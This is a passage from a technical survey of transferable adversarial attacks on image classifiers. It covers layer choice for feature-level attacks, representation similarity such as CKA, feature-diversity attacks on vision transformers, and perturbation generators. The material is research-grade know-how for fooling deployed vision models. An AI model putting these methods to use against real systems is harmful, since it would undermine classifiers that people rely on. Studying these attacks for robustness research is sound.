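Inkawhich and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved images along the two directions in which the clean data vary most. On CIFAR-10, the curves for this distance resembled the transfer curves. On ImageNet, attacking layers 10 to 15 moved images furthest, but layer 7 was arguably the best to attack. They call none of these results conclusive.

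An attacker could compute all these measures without access to the victim model. But the comparisons are based on what layers already known to transfer well have in common. To show that the measures can replace the last-peak rule, researchers would need to test them on new surrogates, choosing the layer before seeing any transfer results.

### Several layers at once

Attacking many layers makes the choice of any one layer less important. TAP and the Feature Disruptive Attack use most or all of them. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues built the multi-layer version of the Feature Distribution Attack by adding one layer at a time, using held-out ImageNet photographs and a second network as a stand-in victim.

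The table gives the percentage of images that each victim model assigned to the chosen class. The surrogate was DenseNet-121, the stand-in was ResNet-50, and the attack used no output term.

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 (stand-in) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-201 | MobileNet-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 26.3 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 12.6 |
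| 4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 67.5 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 68.2 | 22.4 |

The fourth layer accounts for most of the gain. The third adds almost nothing, so an attacker who stopped searching there would never have tried the fourth. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gains are spread more evenly across layers.

The extra layers also help when the attack starts from random noise instead of a clean image. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with 200 steps, no pixel budget, and the output term included. The success rate for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 46.9% with one layer to 65.8% with four.

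They then compared adding layers with adding surrogates to a targeted momentum attack. Attacking several layers did much better in almost all cases. The momentum attack improved sharply mainly when the added surrogate belonged to the same family as the victim, for example when VGG-19 was added and the victim was VGG-16. However, the momentum attack ran for only ten steps, which is too few for a strong targeted output-level attack.

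Attacking a single layer was enough to raise the probability of the target class in the victim's middle layers, and attacking more layers extended the rise to earlier and later ones.

### Leakage from the victims

Leakage occurs when researchers use results on the victim models to set up an attack and then report its success on the same models. Wang and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each surrogate and then picked one "according to the empirical results", which were success rates on victim models. A real attacker wouldn't have those results. *Feature Augmentation* likewise uses the layers that gave the highest average success rate on its victims.

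Later attacks have the same problem when they reuse FIA's layers, as the Random Patch Attack does and as FMAA does on three of four surrogates. In the FIA paper, Wang and colleagues also ran representation distortion and the Feature Disruptive Attack at FIA's layers, although the latter was designed to use every nonlinearity. Some of FIA's lead over these two attacks may therefore come from the choice of layer.

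Part of the advantage from leakage is luck. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 points. If six layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about 1.8 points on average. The real excess should be smaller because every layer is tested on the same images. An excess of this size is small compared with FIA's lead of about 25 points over MI-FGSM, but it is close to some of the gains between successive feature-level attacks.

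The other part comes from actually fitting the layer to the victims, and the evidence suggests that this is small too. When Huang and colleagues used I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as baselines, each surrogate had the same best layer for all three victims. Tuning the layer on any one victim would therefore have found the best layer for the other two, even with GoogLeNet, where the last-peak rule missed it. With the other baselines, the best layer sometimes varied between victims.

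Inkawhich and colleagues argue for tuning the layers on a pair of networks the attacker owns, one of them a stand-in for the victim, and then attacking the unknown network. Their results support this. Going from one layer to five raised attack success by 24 points on the stand-in, ResNet-50, and by 24 on VGG-16 and 33 on DenseNet-201, which were not used in the search. The gain on MobileNet-v2 was only 12 points, but success started lower and roughly doubled, as it did on the other victims.

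The approach works only to the extent that the stand-in resembles the real victim. The experiments that found the same best layer for every victim used only convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence that a layer tuned on a convolutional stand-in will work well against a vision transformer.

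## Why networks of different architecture share features

Whichever layer the attacker picks, the attack can transfer only if the victim responds to the change made there. The usual explanation for why feature-level attacks transfer well consists of four claims:

1. Networks that learn from similar images learn similar features, even when their architectures differ.
2. Networks share the features in their middle layers most.
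3. An image that disturbs a shared feature in the surrogate disturbs it in the victim too.
4. Feature-level attacks transfer better than output-level ones because of this sharing.

Even if the first three are true, the last could be false. A hidden-layer objective might help simply because it is easier to optimise.

### Matching units between networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an AlexNet-style network on ImageNet, varying only the random starting weights. All four reached an accuracy of 58.7% to 58.8%. For each feature map in one copy, they found the map in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated best with it over the validation images.

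They also trained a linear map to predict each unit in one copy from the units in another, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the lowest prediction error across the penalties they tried and the error under the strongest penalty, which severely restricts the weights.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units with no match above 0.5 correlation (%) | 17 | 37 | 63 | 92 | 75 |
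| Lowest error of the linear map | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.436 |
| Error under the strongest penalty | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

Li and colleagues compared copies of a network that had the same architecture and training data. In the first layer, most units have a close counterpart in the other copy, and a linear map between the copies removes about two thirds of the error. In the fourth layer, only 8% of units have a counterpart, and the map removes about an eighth of the error. Li and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about the upper three layers, because training may have failed to find a better map. Networks with different architectures probably match no better, unit by unit, than these copies do.

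An attack doesn't need individual units to match, though. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces where another uses five. The sixth unit then has no partner, although both networks represent the same thing. Suppose that the victim's activations are a linear transformation $A$ of the surrogate's. A feature discrepancy $d$ in the surrogate then becomes $A d$ in the victim. If the victim's logit weights are $w'$, its logit changes by

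$$w' \cdot (A d) = (A^\top w') \cdot d$$

The victim behaves like a network that applies the weights $A^\top w'$ to the surrogate's own layer, as in the three-unit example, where the victim combined the same units differently. The attack fails only to the extent that $d$ lies in directions orthogonal to these weights. The linear map is therefore the more relevant of the two measurements, and it also shows much less sharing above the second layer.

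### Centred kernel alignment

To compare networks with different numbers of units, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA measures whether two layers agree about which images resemble each other, without pairing any units. It takes the same $m$ images through both networks and collects the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

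$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\| X^\top Y \|_F^2}{\| X^\top X \|_F \, \| Y^\top Y \|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ list how similar each pair of images looks to each layer, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activation space or scaling all its units equally leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a single unit does not, according to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019).

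*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that Kornblith and colleagues found CKA could identify the corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture trained from different starting weights, while the older indices they tried could not.

A high score doesn't guarantee transfer, however, and a moderate one doesn't rule it out. Take four images and three units whose centred activations are

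$$p = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad q = (1, -1, 1, -1), \qquad r = (1, -1, -1, 1)$$

If the surrogate's layer contains only $p$ and the victim's contains $p$ and $q$, CKA is 0.71, yet an attack on $p$ disturbs the same unit in the victim. If the surrogate's layer instead contains $10p$ and $q$, and the victim's contains $10p$ and $r$, CKA is 0.9999 because $10p$ varies much more than $q$ or $r$. But if the surrogate's class score depends on $q$ and the victim's on $r$, an attack on $q$ has no effect on the victim. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which ordinary images vary most, and an adversarial perturbation may lie along others.

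Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, computed CKA for every pair among 20 convolutional networks. The average was 0.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The most similar pair, at 0.57, was SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, two small networks for mobile devices. The least similar pair, at 0.32, was VGG-11 with batch normalisation and the much deeper DenseNet-201.

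These scores appear to average over all pairs of layers, including the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other, so even two copies of one network would score below 1. Klause and Bunzel therefore also computed Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages only over layers at similar relative depth. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, with high values within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families. Convolutional networks of different design are thus moderately similar in which images they represent as alike, but this does not show that they learn the same features. The 20 networks also include no transformers, which convolutional surrogates fool much less often.

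### Early layers match best

In both studies, networks were most similar in their earliest layers, which contradicts the claim that they share their middle layers most. Li and colleagues found the worst matches in the fourth of five layers. Klause and Bunzel found that CKA declined through the middle layers and rose slightly near the output, where the networks all have similar classification layers.

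Some of the early agreement may have little to do with learning. The first layers stay close to the pixels, so two images with similar pixels will have similar representations in both networks. The layer type with the highest score in Klause and Bunzel's comparison is DataParallel, a software wrapper that spreads work over several graphics processors and learns nothing. Klause and Bunzel explain the early agreement by saying that early layers detect edges and textures, which any image classifier needs. Li and colleagues' unit matches support this explanation because they compare what each learned unit responds to.

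Most attacks transfer better from middle layers than from early ones, even if early layers are the most alike. This may be because an attack can change early activations only a little. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so if each pixel can change by at most 16, the unit's activation can change by at most 16 times the sum of the absolute weights. A later unit combines many such changes, so its activation can move much further from its clean value.

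The measurements by Huang and colleagues don't support this reply. They found room to make the disturbance larger than I-FGSM's in the early layers, but not in the last ones. The weaker transfer from early layers seems to come from a poorly aimed guide.

The middle layers are probably a compromise between the early layers, whose features networks share most widely, and the later layers, whose features are more closely related to the class. Perturbation decay also worked well at the first layer of ResNet-50, which would be surprising if the method relied on features that networks share only in their middle layers.

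### Disturbing pixels and disturbing activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation usually don't. The representation attacks they study differ from feature-level attacks. They add a vector directly to one model's hidden activations, then test transfer by adding the same vector to another model's activations. A feature-level attack uses a hidden layer to choose the perturbation but changes only the pixels, and each network then computes its own activations from the altered image.

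Two networks can compute exactly the same function through different representations. For example, one network has activations $\phi(x)$ and output $w \cdot \phi(x)$, and the other has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Their outputs are always equal, so altering an image changes both by the same amount. But if the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to each network's activations, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which generally differ.

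If $Q$ is a random rotation, the vector that harms the first network most is as likely to help the second as to harm it. For a layer with $H$ units, the average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2 / (\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first, or 3.5% with 512 units.

Suppose the victim's three-unit layer computes the same features as the surrogate's but stores them in the order $(h_2, h_3, h_1)$, with matching weights.

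| | Surrogate's activations | Surrogate's logit | Victim's activations | Victim's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | (4, 4, 1) | 5 | (4, 1, 4) | 5 |
| Candidate A, an altered image | (2, 4, 2) | 2 | (4, 2, 2) | 2 |
| A's discrepancy (−2, 0, +1) added to the activations | (2, 4, 2) | 2 | (2, 1, 5) | 5 |

The altered image works on both networks. Adding the discrepancy directly to the victim's activations changes the wrong units and leaves the logit at 5.

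Gupta and colleagues tested their claim on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random seed, all about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They optimised a single perturbation, applied either to the pixels or to the activations of one of four hidden layers, to make the networks assign 20 images of one class to another class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly worse, on networks they weren't optimised on. Activation perturbations transferred much less, and optimising them on up to seven networks at once didn't help. Among the hidden layers, the first gave the best transfer, which fits the finding that early layers are the most alike across networks.

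The perturbation limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If these are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255, so the pixel results probably overstate how well ordinary attacks transfer. The comparison still shows that even networks with the same architecture and training data store their features in different coordinates. This doesn't hinder a pixel attack as long as the two sets of coordinates describe the same features. The proof assumes they do by starting from two networks with identical outputs, but real networks share only part of what they compute.

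Experiments on language models show that centered kernel alignment (CKA) can miss differences in coordinates between representations. Perturbations of the representation transferred between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model fine-tuned on different data, which had a CKA above 0.99 and an average cosine similarity between their activations above 0.9. The attacks mostly failed between independently developed models, where some pairs also had a CKA as high as 0.99 but the cosine similarity was below 0.05. CKA's indifference to rotation is an advantage for image attacks, which don't need the coordinates to agree as attacks that add vectors to activations do.

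### Features that people cannot see

People can still easily recognise an object after an attack destroys features that a classifier uses to identify it. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that people don't perceive and small pixel changes can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalise using these features, and other classifiers trained on similar images will learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses them for one network therefore reverses them for the others.

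The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) slightly altered ordinary training images so that a classifier assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. A new classifier was then trained on the altered images, with the wrong classes as their labels. To a person, every image looked mislabelled, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. In the strictest version, a fixed rule determined the wrong class from the true one, so a classifier that relied on the visible object would have got the test images wrong. Accuracy was still well above chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns of the chosen class that also occur in real photographs.

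Ilyas and colleagues also trained several architectures on such images, which they built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This is direct evidence that adversarial examples transfer better between networks that share more features, though it comes from only a handful of architectures.

The idea that classifiers share faint patterns partly conflicts with the reasoning behind FIA, which treats these patterns as specific to the surrogate and uses random masks to suppress them. If many faint patterns are shared, masking could remove useful targets along with useless ones. Both views can be true if only some faint patterns are shared and the masks remove more of the unshared ones. The relabelling experiment also doesn't show that everything in a perturbation is a shared feature. Attacks overfit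 to the surrogate, so some of the changes they make probably matter only to that network.

### Transfer to hand-designed features

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested attacks on classifiers that learn no hidden features and instead use the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed description of an image. HOG converts the image to greyscale, divides it into cells and counts the edges in each cell by direction. In the basic setting, 64 cells with six directions each give 384 numbers.

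Hsain and colleagues used a VGG-16 network to generate FGSM and PGD adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 4. The table gives percentage accuracies in the basic setting. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on images that the classifier has not seen.

| Classifier on HOG features | Cross-validation | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
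| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |

Three of the four classifiers are far more accurate on the clean images than in cross-validation, apparently because Hsain and colleagues tested them on their training images. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores those images, and it is more accurate on their attacked versions than on clean images in cross-validation. Much of its drop in accuracy under attack probably comes from losing the advantage of memorisation. Random noise might cause the same loss, but Hsain and colleagues report no test with it.

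The linear classifier is the most informative because its two clean-accuracy figures are nearly equal. It lost about a third of its accuracy under FGSM and a little under a quarter under PGD. AlexNet, a convolutional network attacked in the same study, lost 14% under FGSM.

This suggests that some transfer doesn't depend on shared learned features. Edges matter to almost any image classifier, so a perturbation that disturbs them could cause errors in victim models that have little else in common with the surrogate. The importance of edges also makes the high similarity of early layers more relevant to attacks, because those layers detect edges.

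FGSM did more damage than PGD in every comparison, which Hsain and colleagues describe as a reversal of the usual order. They suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit features specific to VGG-16. This is reasonable, but the pattern isn't limited to hand-designed features. It also appeared in AlexNet and in every undefended victim model in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues when they compared FGSM with I-FGSM.

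### Similarity scores as predictors of transfer

If shared features explain transfer, attacks should transfer better between more similar networks. Klause and Bunzel tested this with their 20 networks and 14 attack variants. For each attack and each surrogate, they correlated the surrogate's similarity to the other networks with the attack's success on those networks. They found some correlation for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, and none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack showed a consistent correlation across surrogates. Diagonal Box Similarity did no better than CKA.

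They then trained a decision tree to predict the success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, and tested it on a held-out 20% of the data. The table gives the share of predictions within one percentage point of the true rate, and how much the tree reduced the squared error compared with always guessing the average.

| Attacks | Within one point (%) | Reduction in squared error (%) |
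| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box attacks, targeted | 96 | 99 |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 91 | 98 |
| FGSM and PGD, targeted | 4 | −6 |
| FGSM and PGD, untargeted | 1 | −19 |

Klause and Bunzel present the first two rows as a sign that similarity can predict transfer. A simpler explanation is that the number of layers almost identifies each network. The tree could learn that SqueezeNet is hard to fool and RegNet is easy to fool without using similarity, and this would also help on the held-back pairs because they involve networks in its training data. For FGSM and PGD, the attacks most like those that feature-level methods build on, the tree did worse than always predicting the average.

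The success rates in Klause and Bunzel's study are also odd. Carlini-Wagner examples fooled other networks 92% to 93% of the time, while the attacks averaged only 87% on the networks they were built for. In contrast, Huang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 correctly classified 84% of the Carlini-Wagner examples from ResNet-18. Nearly all of Klause and Bunzel's rates are high, which leaves little variation for similarity to explain, so their study is weak evidence either way.

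Properties of the individual networks seemed to matter more. Attacks from small, simple networks such as AlexNet transferred best, and large networks were the easiest to fool. Averaged over attacks, the success rate was 87% on the largest RegNet and 68% on SqueezeNet.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless treat the link between CKA and transfer as established. They recommend testing a model with attacks from at least one surrogate with high CKA to it and one with low CKA, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. Both are two standard deviations from the average in Klause and Bunzel's data, so few pairs of networks would qualify. Testing with varied surrogates is sensible, but the paper has no new transfer measurements showing that CKA is a good way to choose them.

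### Easier optimisation as a rival explanation

The rival explanation is that feature-level attacks do better because they skip the surrogate's last layers and so have a simpler objective. For example, FIA's fixed weighted sum avoids several nonlinear operations and the softmax, and keeps the attack moving in a steady direction. None of these advantages requires the victim to share the surrogate's features.

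Huang and colleagues suggest that their attack can beat its own baseline on the surrogate because its loss is easier to optimise, though they offer this only as a hypothesis and only for the surrogate. Running the attack after MI-FGSM, with the layer that worked best on the surrogate, cut DenseNet-121's accuracy to 0.8%, compared with 6.4% for MI-FGSM alone. It also beat MI-FGSM on the other three surrogates. On ResNet-18 and SENet-18, the best layer was the final one, whose outputs are the logits, so the gain there came from the simpler objective and not from a hidden layer.

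Perturbation decay, feature noise and clean feature mixing all use an output-level loss and improve transfer by changing how the attack computes its gradients. In targeted attacks, the large advantage of feature-level methods seemed to disappear once output-level attacks ran for longer with a better loss.

Easier optimisation alone can't fully explain transfer, because attacks that do better on the surrogate often don't do better on the victims, as a comparison of FIA and MI-FGSM shows. FIA's ablation is stronger evidence, because raw and averaged gradients gave equally simple objectives at the same layer, but the averaged version transferred far better.

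If feature-level attacks transfer better because they skip the last layers, which contain most of the surrogate's quirks, then shared features still explain the improvement. Skipping those layers helps only if the layers below contain fewer quirks, which means that other networks compute something more like them. The true rival explanation is the narrower claim that a simpler objective would help by the same amount whether or not the victim shared the attacked features.

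### An experiment to separate the explanations

One way to test the narrower claim is to run two attacks that are equally easy to optimise but aim at shared and unshared features:

1. Pass many images through the surrogate and a reference network, and fit a linear map from the surrogate's activations at the chosen layer to the reference network's.
2. Split the guide direction $v$ into a part $v_s$, along directions that the map uses, and a part $v_p$, along directions that it ignores.
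3. Run the same attack once with $v_s$ and once with $v_p$, and stop each when it has lowered the surrogate's true-class logit by the same amount.
4. Compare the two sets of images on victims other than the reference network.

Both objectives are weighted sums of the same layer's activations, so neither is simpler than the other. If shared features explain the gain, the images from $v_s$ should transfer better. If only the simplicity of the objective matters, the two sets of images should transfer about equally well.

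Suppose that neither the reference network nor the victim uses unit 2 of the three-unit layer, and that the victim's logit is $h_1 - 0.5\,h_3$. A change of (−1, 0, +1), which alters only shared units, and a change of (0, −4, 0), which alters only the unshared unit, each lower the surrogate's logit by 2. The first change lowers the victim's logit by 1.5, and the second has no effect on it.

A map fitted only to clean photographs could make a shared non-robust feature appear unshared, because these images vary little along the directions that a perturbation exploits. Including adversarial examples from several other networks in the fitting data would reduce this problem. The pixel budget may also prevent the attack on $v_p$ from lowering the logit as far as the attack on $v_s$, in which case both attacks would need to stop at a smaller reduction.

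A second experiment would keep the attack fixed and vary how much the victims share features with the surrogate. Researchers could train several victims to the same accuracy, penalising each one's similarity to the surrogate at the attacked layer by a different amount, then measure how far FIA beats MI-FGSM on each. If sharing explains FIA's advantage, the gap should narrow as similarity falls. Under the optimisation account, it should stay roughly constant. Comparing the two attacks on each victim also helps control for the penalty making some victims easier or harder to fool in general.

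## Feature losses for vision transformers and for perturbation generators

Most of the attacks described so far use a convolutional surrogate and run a separate search for each image. Feature losses also work on vision transformers, whose hidden layers have a different structure, and can be used to train a single network that outputs a perturbation for any image in one pass.

### Tokens and blocks

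A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector called a token, often with 768 numbers. A stack of blocks, usually 12 or more, then updates the tokens. In each block, attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens for every token, with positive weights that add up to 1. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Skip connections add each step's input to its output. Many designs also include an extra class token, which the top layer uses to make the prediction.

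In this plain design, every block outputs a table of the same size, with one row per token, for example 196 rows of 768 numbers. A mid-level feature is the table from one of the middle blocks. A distance or a weighted sum like FIA's works on it without change, because both need only activations and their gradients.

### Making the tokens alike

Attention averages over tokens, so the tokens tend to become more similar as they pass through a transformer's blocks, which researchers call feature collapse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, designed an attack objective that exploits this weakness by speeding up the collapse.

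Let $z$ be the table at one block, with $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ as its rows. Its feature diversity is its distance from the nearest table in which all rows are the same:

$$r(z) = \min_{z_0} \| z - \mathbf{1} z_0^\top \|_F$$

Setting the derivative of the squared distance, $2n z_0 - 2 z^\top \mathbf{1}$, to zero gives $z_0 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i z_i$, the average token. So $r(z)^2$ is the sum of the tokens' squared distances from their average. The attack minimises

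$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_{k \in S} \big[ \log r(z_k(x')) \big]^\beta \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 16$$

over a set of blocks $S$, with 30 signed steps of size 3. The exponent $\beta$ imitates the way collapse accelerates in a real transformer. The objective uses no label. It resembles dispersion reduction, which flattens a whole feature map, but it measures the spread of each channel around that channel's own mean.

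Suppose a block has three tokens, (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2) and their diversity is 4. Moving them to (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) halves the diversity and leaves the average unchanged. If the rest of the network only averaged the tokens and took a weighted sum, the class scores wouldn't change. The attack therefore depends on later blocks using the differences between tokens.

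Gao and colleagues measure the tokens inside each block, after attention and before the feed-forward network. To choose the blocks, they computed CKA between the layers of one transformer, DeiT-B-Distilled, on 50 clean images. The layers fell into three groups, and the attack uses the middle one, which is blocks 5 to 9 in most transformers. Choosing blocks this way doesn't require a victim model. For the larger ViT-L, however, they judged the middle group too specific to the model and attacked blocks 5 to 12 instead.

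Their theoretical argument is less rigorous than they present it. They state that no singular value of the attention matrix exceeds 1, so attention can only shrink the differences between tokens. But that limit applies to the magnitudes of the eigenvalues, and a matrix whose rows sum to 1 can have singular values above 1. Their measurements on one randomly chosen image do show attention removing differences between tokens and skip connections restoring some of them.

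### From transformers to other networks

The table gives fooling rates for adversarial examples built on ViT-L/16. The fooling rate is the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images whose predicted label changed. PNA is an older attack for transformers that skips the attention weights when it computes gradients. Mixer-B/16 splits images into patches as a vision transformer does, but uses feed-forward networks in place of attention.

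| Victim | MI-FGSM | PNA | Feature diversity | Feature diversity with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 48.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| CaiT-S (transformer) | 37.7 | 45.0 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 35.1 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

Without momentum, the new objective beats MI-FGSM by 8 to 18 points on the two transformers, by almost 30 on Mixer-B/16, and by only 2 on ResNet-50. Another of the older transformer attacks reached 38.9% on ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues attribute the Mixer-B/16 result to the feed-forward layers that model shares with transformers. The shared patch grid could also explain it, because a perturbation that fits the surrogate's patches also fits the Mixer's.

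How well the attack transfers to convolutional victims depends on the surrogate. ConViT-B is a transformer whose early layers behave partly like convolutions. Examples built on it with momentum fooled ResNet-50 49.1% of the time and ResNet-101 44.7%, compared with 32.9% and 18.2% for MI-FGSM. The same examples fooled ViT-L only 24.1% of the time, so they transferred about twice as well to convolutional networks as to another transformer. Examples built on the other surrogates fooled ViT-L at most 27% of the time. How easily a victim is fooled can therefore matter more than whether it belongs to the surrogate's family.

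All of Gao and colleagues' surrogates were transformers, so the evidence on transfer from convolutional networks to transformers comes from other experiments. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SMP-Attack averaged 86.8% success on convolutional victims and 52.6% on transformers. The two sets of results come from different attacks, images and definitions of success, so comparing them can't show which direction is easier. That would require running one attack in both directions between a ResNet and a ViT.

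An objective without labels can also target networks that don't classify images. Adversarial examples built on DeiT-B cut the score of DETR, an object detector, from 44.0 to 15.5, and that of SegFormer, which labels every pixel, from 78.6 to 29.6. Both models use attention, so these results show transfer between tasks more than between architectures.

### A network that outputs the perturbation

A perturbation generator is a network $G$ with parameters $\theta$ that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one, which a projection $P$ clips to the budget. The attacker trains $G$ once against a fixed surrogate. After that, each new image needs one forward pass and no gradients.

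Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), trained such a generator with a loss on a middle layer of the surrogate. Written as a squared distance, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \big\| F_l\big( P(G_\theta(x)) \big) - F_l(x) \big\|_2^2$$

This is representation distortion again, but the attacker now adjusts the generator's parameters to increase the average distortion over a whole dataset. Training works as follows:

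1. Pass a batch of images through the generator and clip the results to the budget.
2. Pass the clean and altered images through the surrogate up to layer $l$.
3. Backpropagate the distance through the surrogate and into the generator, and update only the generator.

Training a generator for one pass over the 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes at least 1.2 million surrogate gradients, as many as FIA needs to attack 30,000 images. The generator is worth training if an attacker has more images than that or needs each perturbation immediately.

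Nakka and Salzmann chose middle layers because they thought these layers were similar across networks. They report that CKA between networks was typically above 0.75 at the layers they used. Klause and Bunzel's average was much lower, at 0.45, probably in part because it also covered layers at very different depths.

Several later generators, starting with the 2022 attack BIA, replace the distance with the cosine between clean and altered activations and are trained to minimize it. The cosine ignores length, so doubling every activation doesn't change the attacker's objective. In the three-unit layer with clean activations (4, 4, 1), the cosine is 0.92 for candidate A, 0.72 for B and 0.93 for C. Cosine therefore ranks C last, while distance wrongly ranked it first.

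*NAT* (2025), by Nakka and Alahi, trains a pool of generators with losses on single neurons instead of a whole layer, then selects an effective one. Huang and colleagues had already found that per-image attacks on some feature maps of one ResNet-18 stage transferred much better than attacks on others. A distance over the whole layer doesn't specify which units to change, so the optimiser mostly changes those that are easiest to move. Selecting a generator by its results on the victims would be another case of leakage.

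### Transfer across architectures and image domains

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several generators, all trained on ImageNet against VGG-16 with a budget of 10. The table gives the victims' scores after the attack, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. The logit loss is from CDA, a 2019 attack, and the distance loss is Nakka and Salzmann's.

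| Victims | No attack | Logit loss | Feature distance | Feature cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 ImageNet classifiers | 73.8 | 50.3 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Bird species | 86.9 | 67.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| Car models | 93.6 | 77.7 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| Aircraft types | 92.1 | 64.4 | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| Segmentation | 74.1 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| Object detection | 61.7 | 29.5 | 25.9 | 24.7 |

The first row covers 11 convolutional networks, six transformers, two Mixer-type networks and two of the newer Mamba networks. The next three rows each average results over three convolutional classifiers trained on a specialised dataset.

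Training the generator on feature distance instead of logits lowers the attacked classifiers' accuracy by only 2 more points on ImageNet, but by 19 to 21 more on birds, cars and aircraft. A loss on the logits teaches the generator to move images between ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may have little effect on a network that separates 100 types of aircraft. The middle layer's features depend less on the class list. But on segmentation, the logit loss did slightly better than either feature loss.

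The generators work poorly against networks trained on adversarial examples. The cosine-trained generator lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 76.3% to 68.5%, and that of an adversarially trained ViT from 48.8% to 45.6%.

Accuracy also obscures some effects of these attacks. On average, the cosine-trained generator caused the 21 ImageNet victims to correctly classify 8.5% of the images they had originally misclassified. A fooling rate counts every changed label, so it would include these corrections as successes.

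### Constraining the generator's early blocks

Jeong and colleagues add a second feature loss, inside the generator, whose middle part has six blocks. They clustered each block's activations, compared the clusters with object outlines, and found that the early blocks matched the outlines best and the late ones worst. Their method tries to keep the first two blocks steady during training.

It uses a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose parameters are a slow running average of the trained copy's:

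$$\theta'_t = 0.999 \, \theta'_{t-1} + 0.001 \, \theta_t$$

If $g_b$ and $g'_b$ are the activations of block $b$ in the trained copy and the teacher, the total loss to minimise is

$$\cos\big( F_l(x), F_l(x') \big) + 0.7 \sum_{b=1}^{2} w_b \max\!\big( 0, \; \tau - \cos(g_b, g'_b) \big)$$

where the weights $w_b$ are learned. The first term is the cosine loss on the surrogate. The second penalises the generator when an early block drifts from the teacher's version, and vanishes once their cosine reaches the threshold $\tau$. The constraint adds nothing to the cost of using the generator.

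The next table shows how adding the constraint to four generators changed victim accuracy, in percentage points. PDCL is a strong 2024 attack that also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

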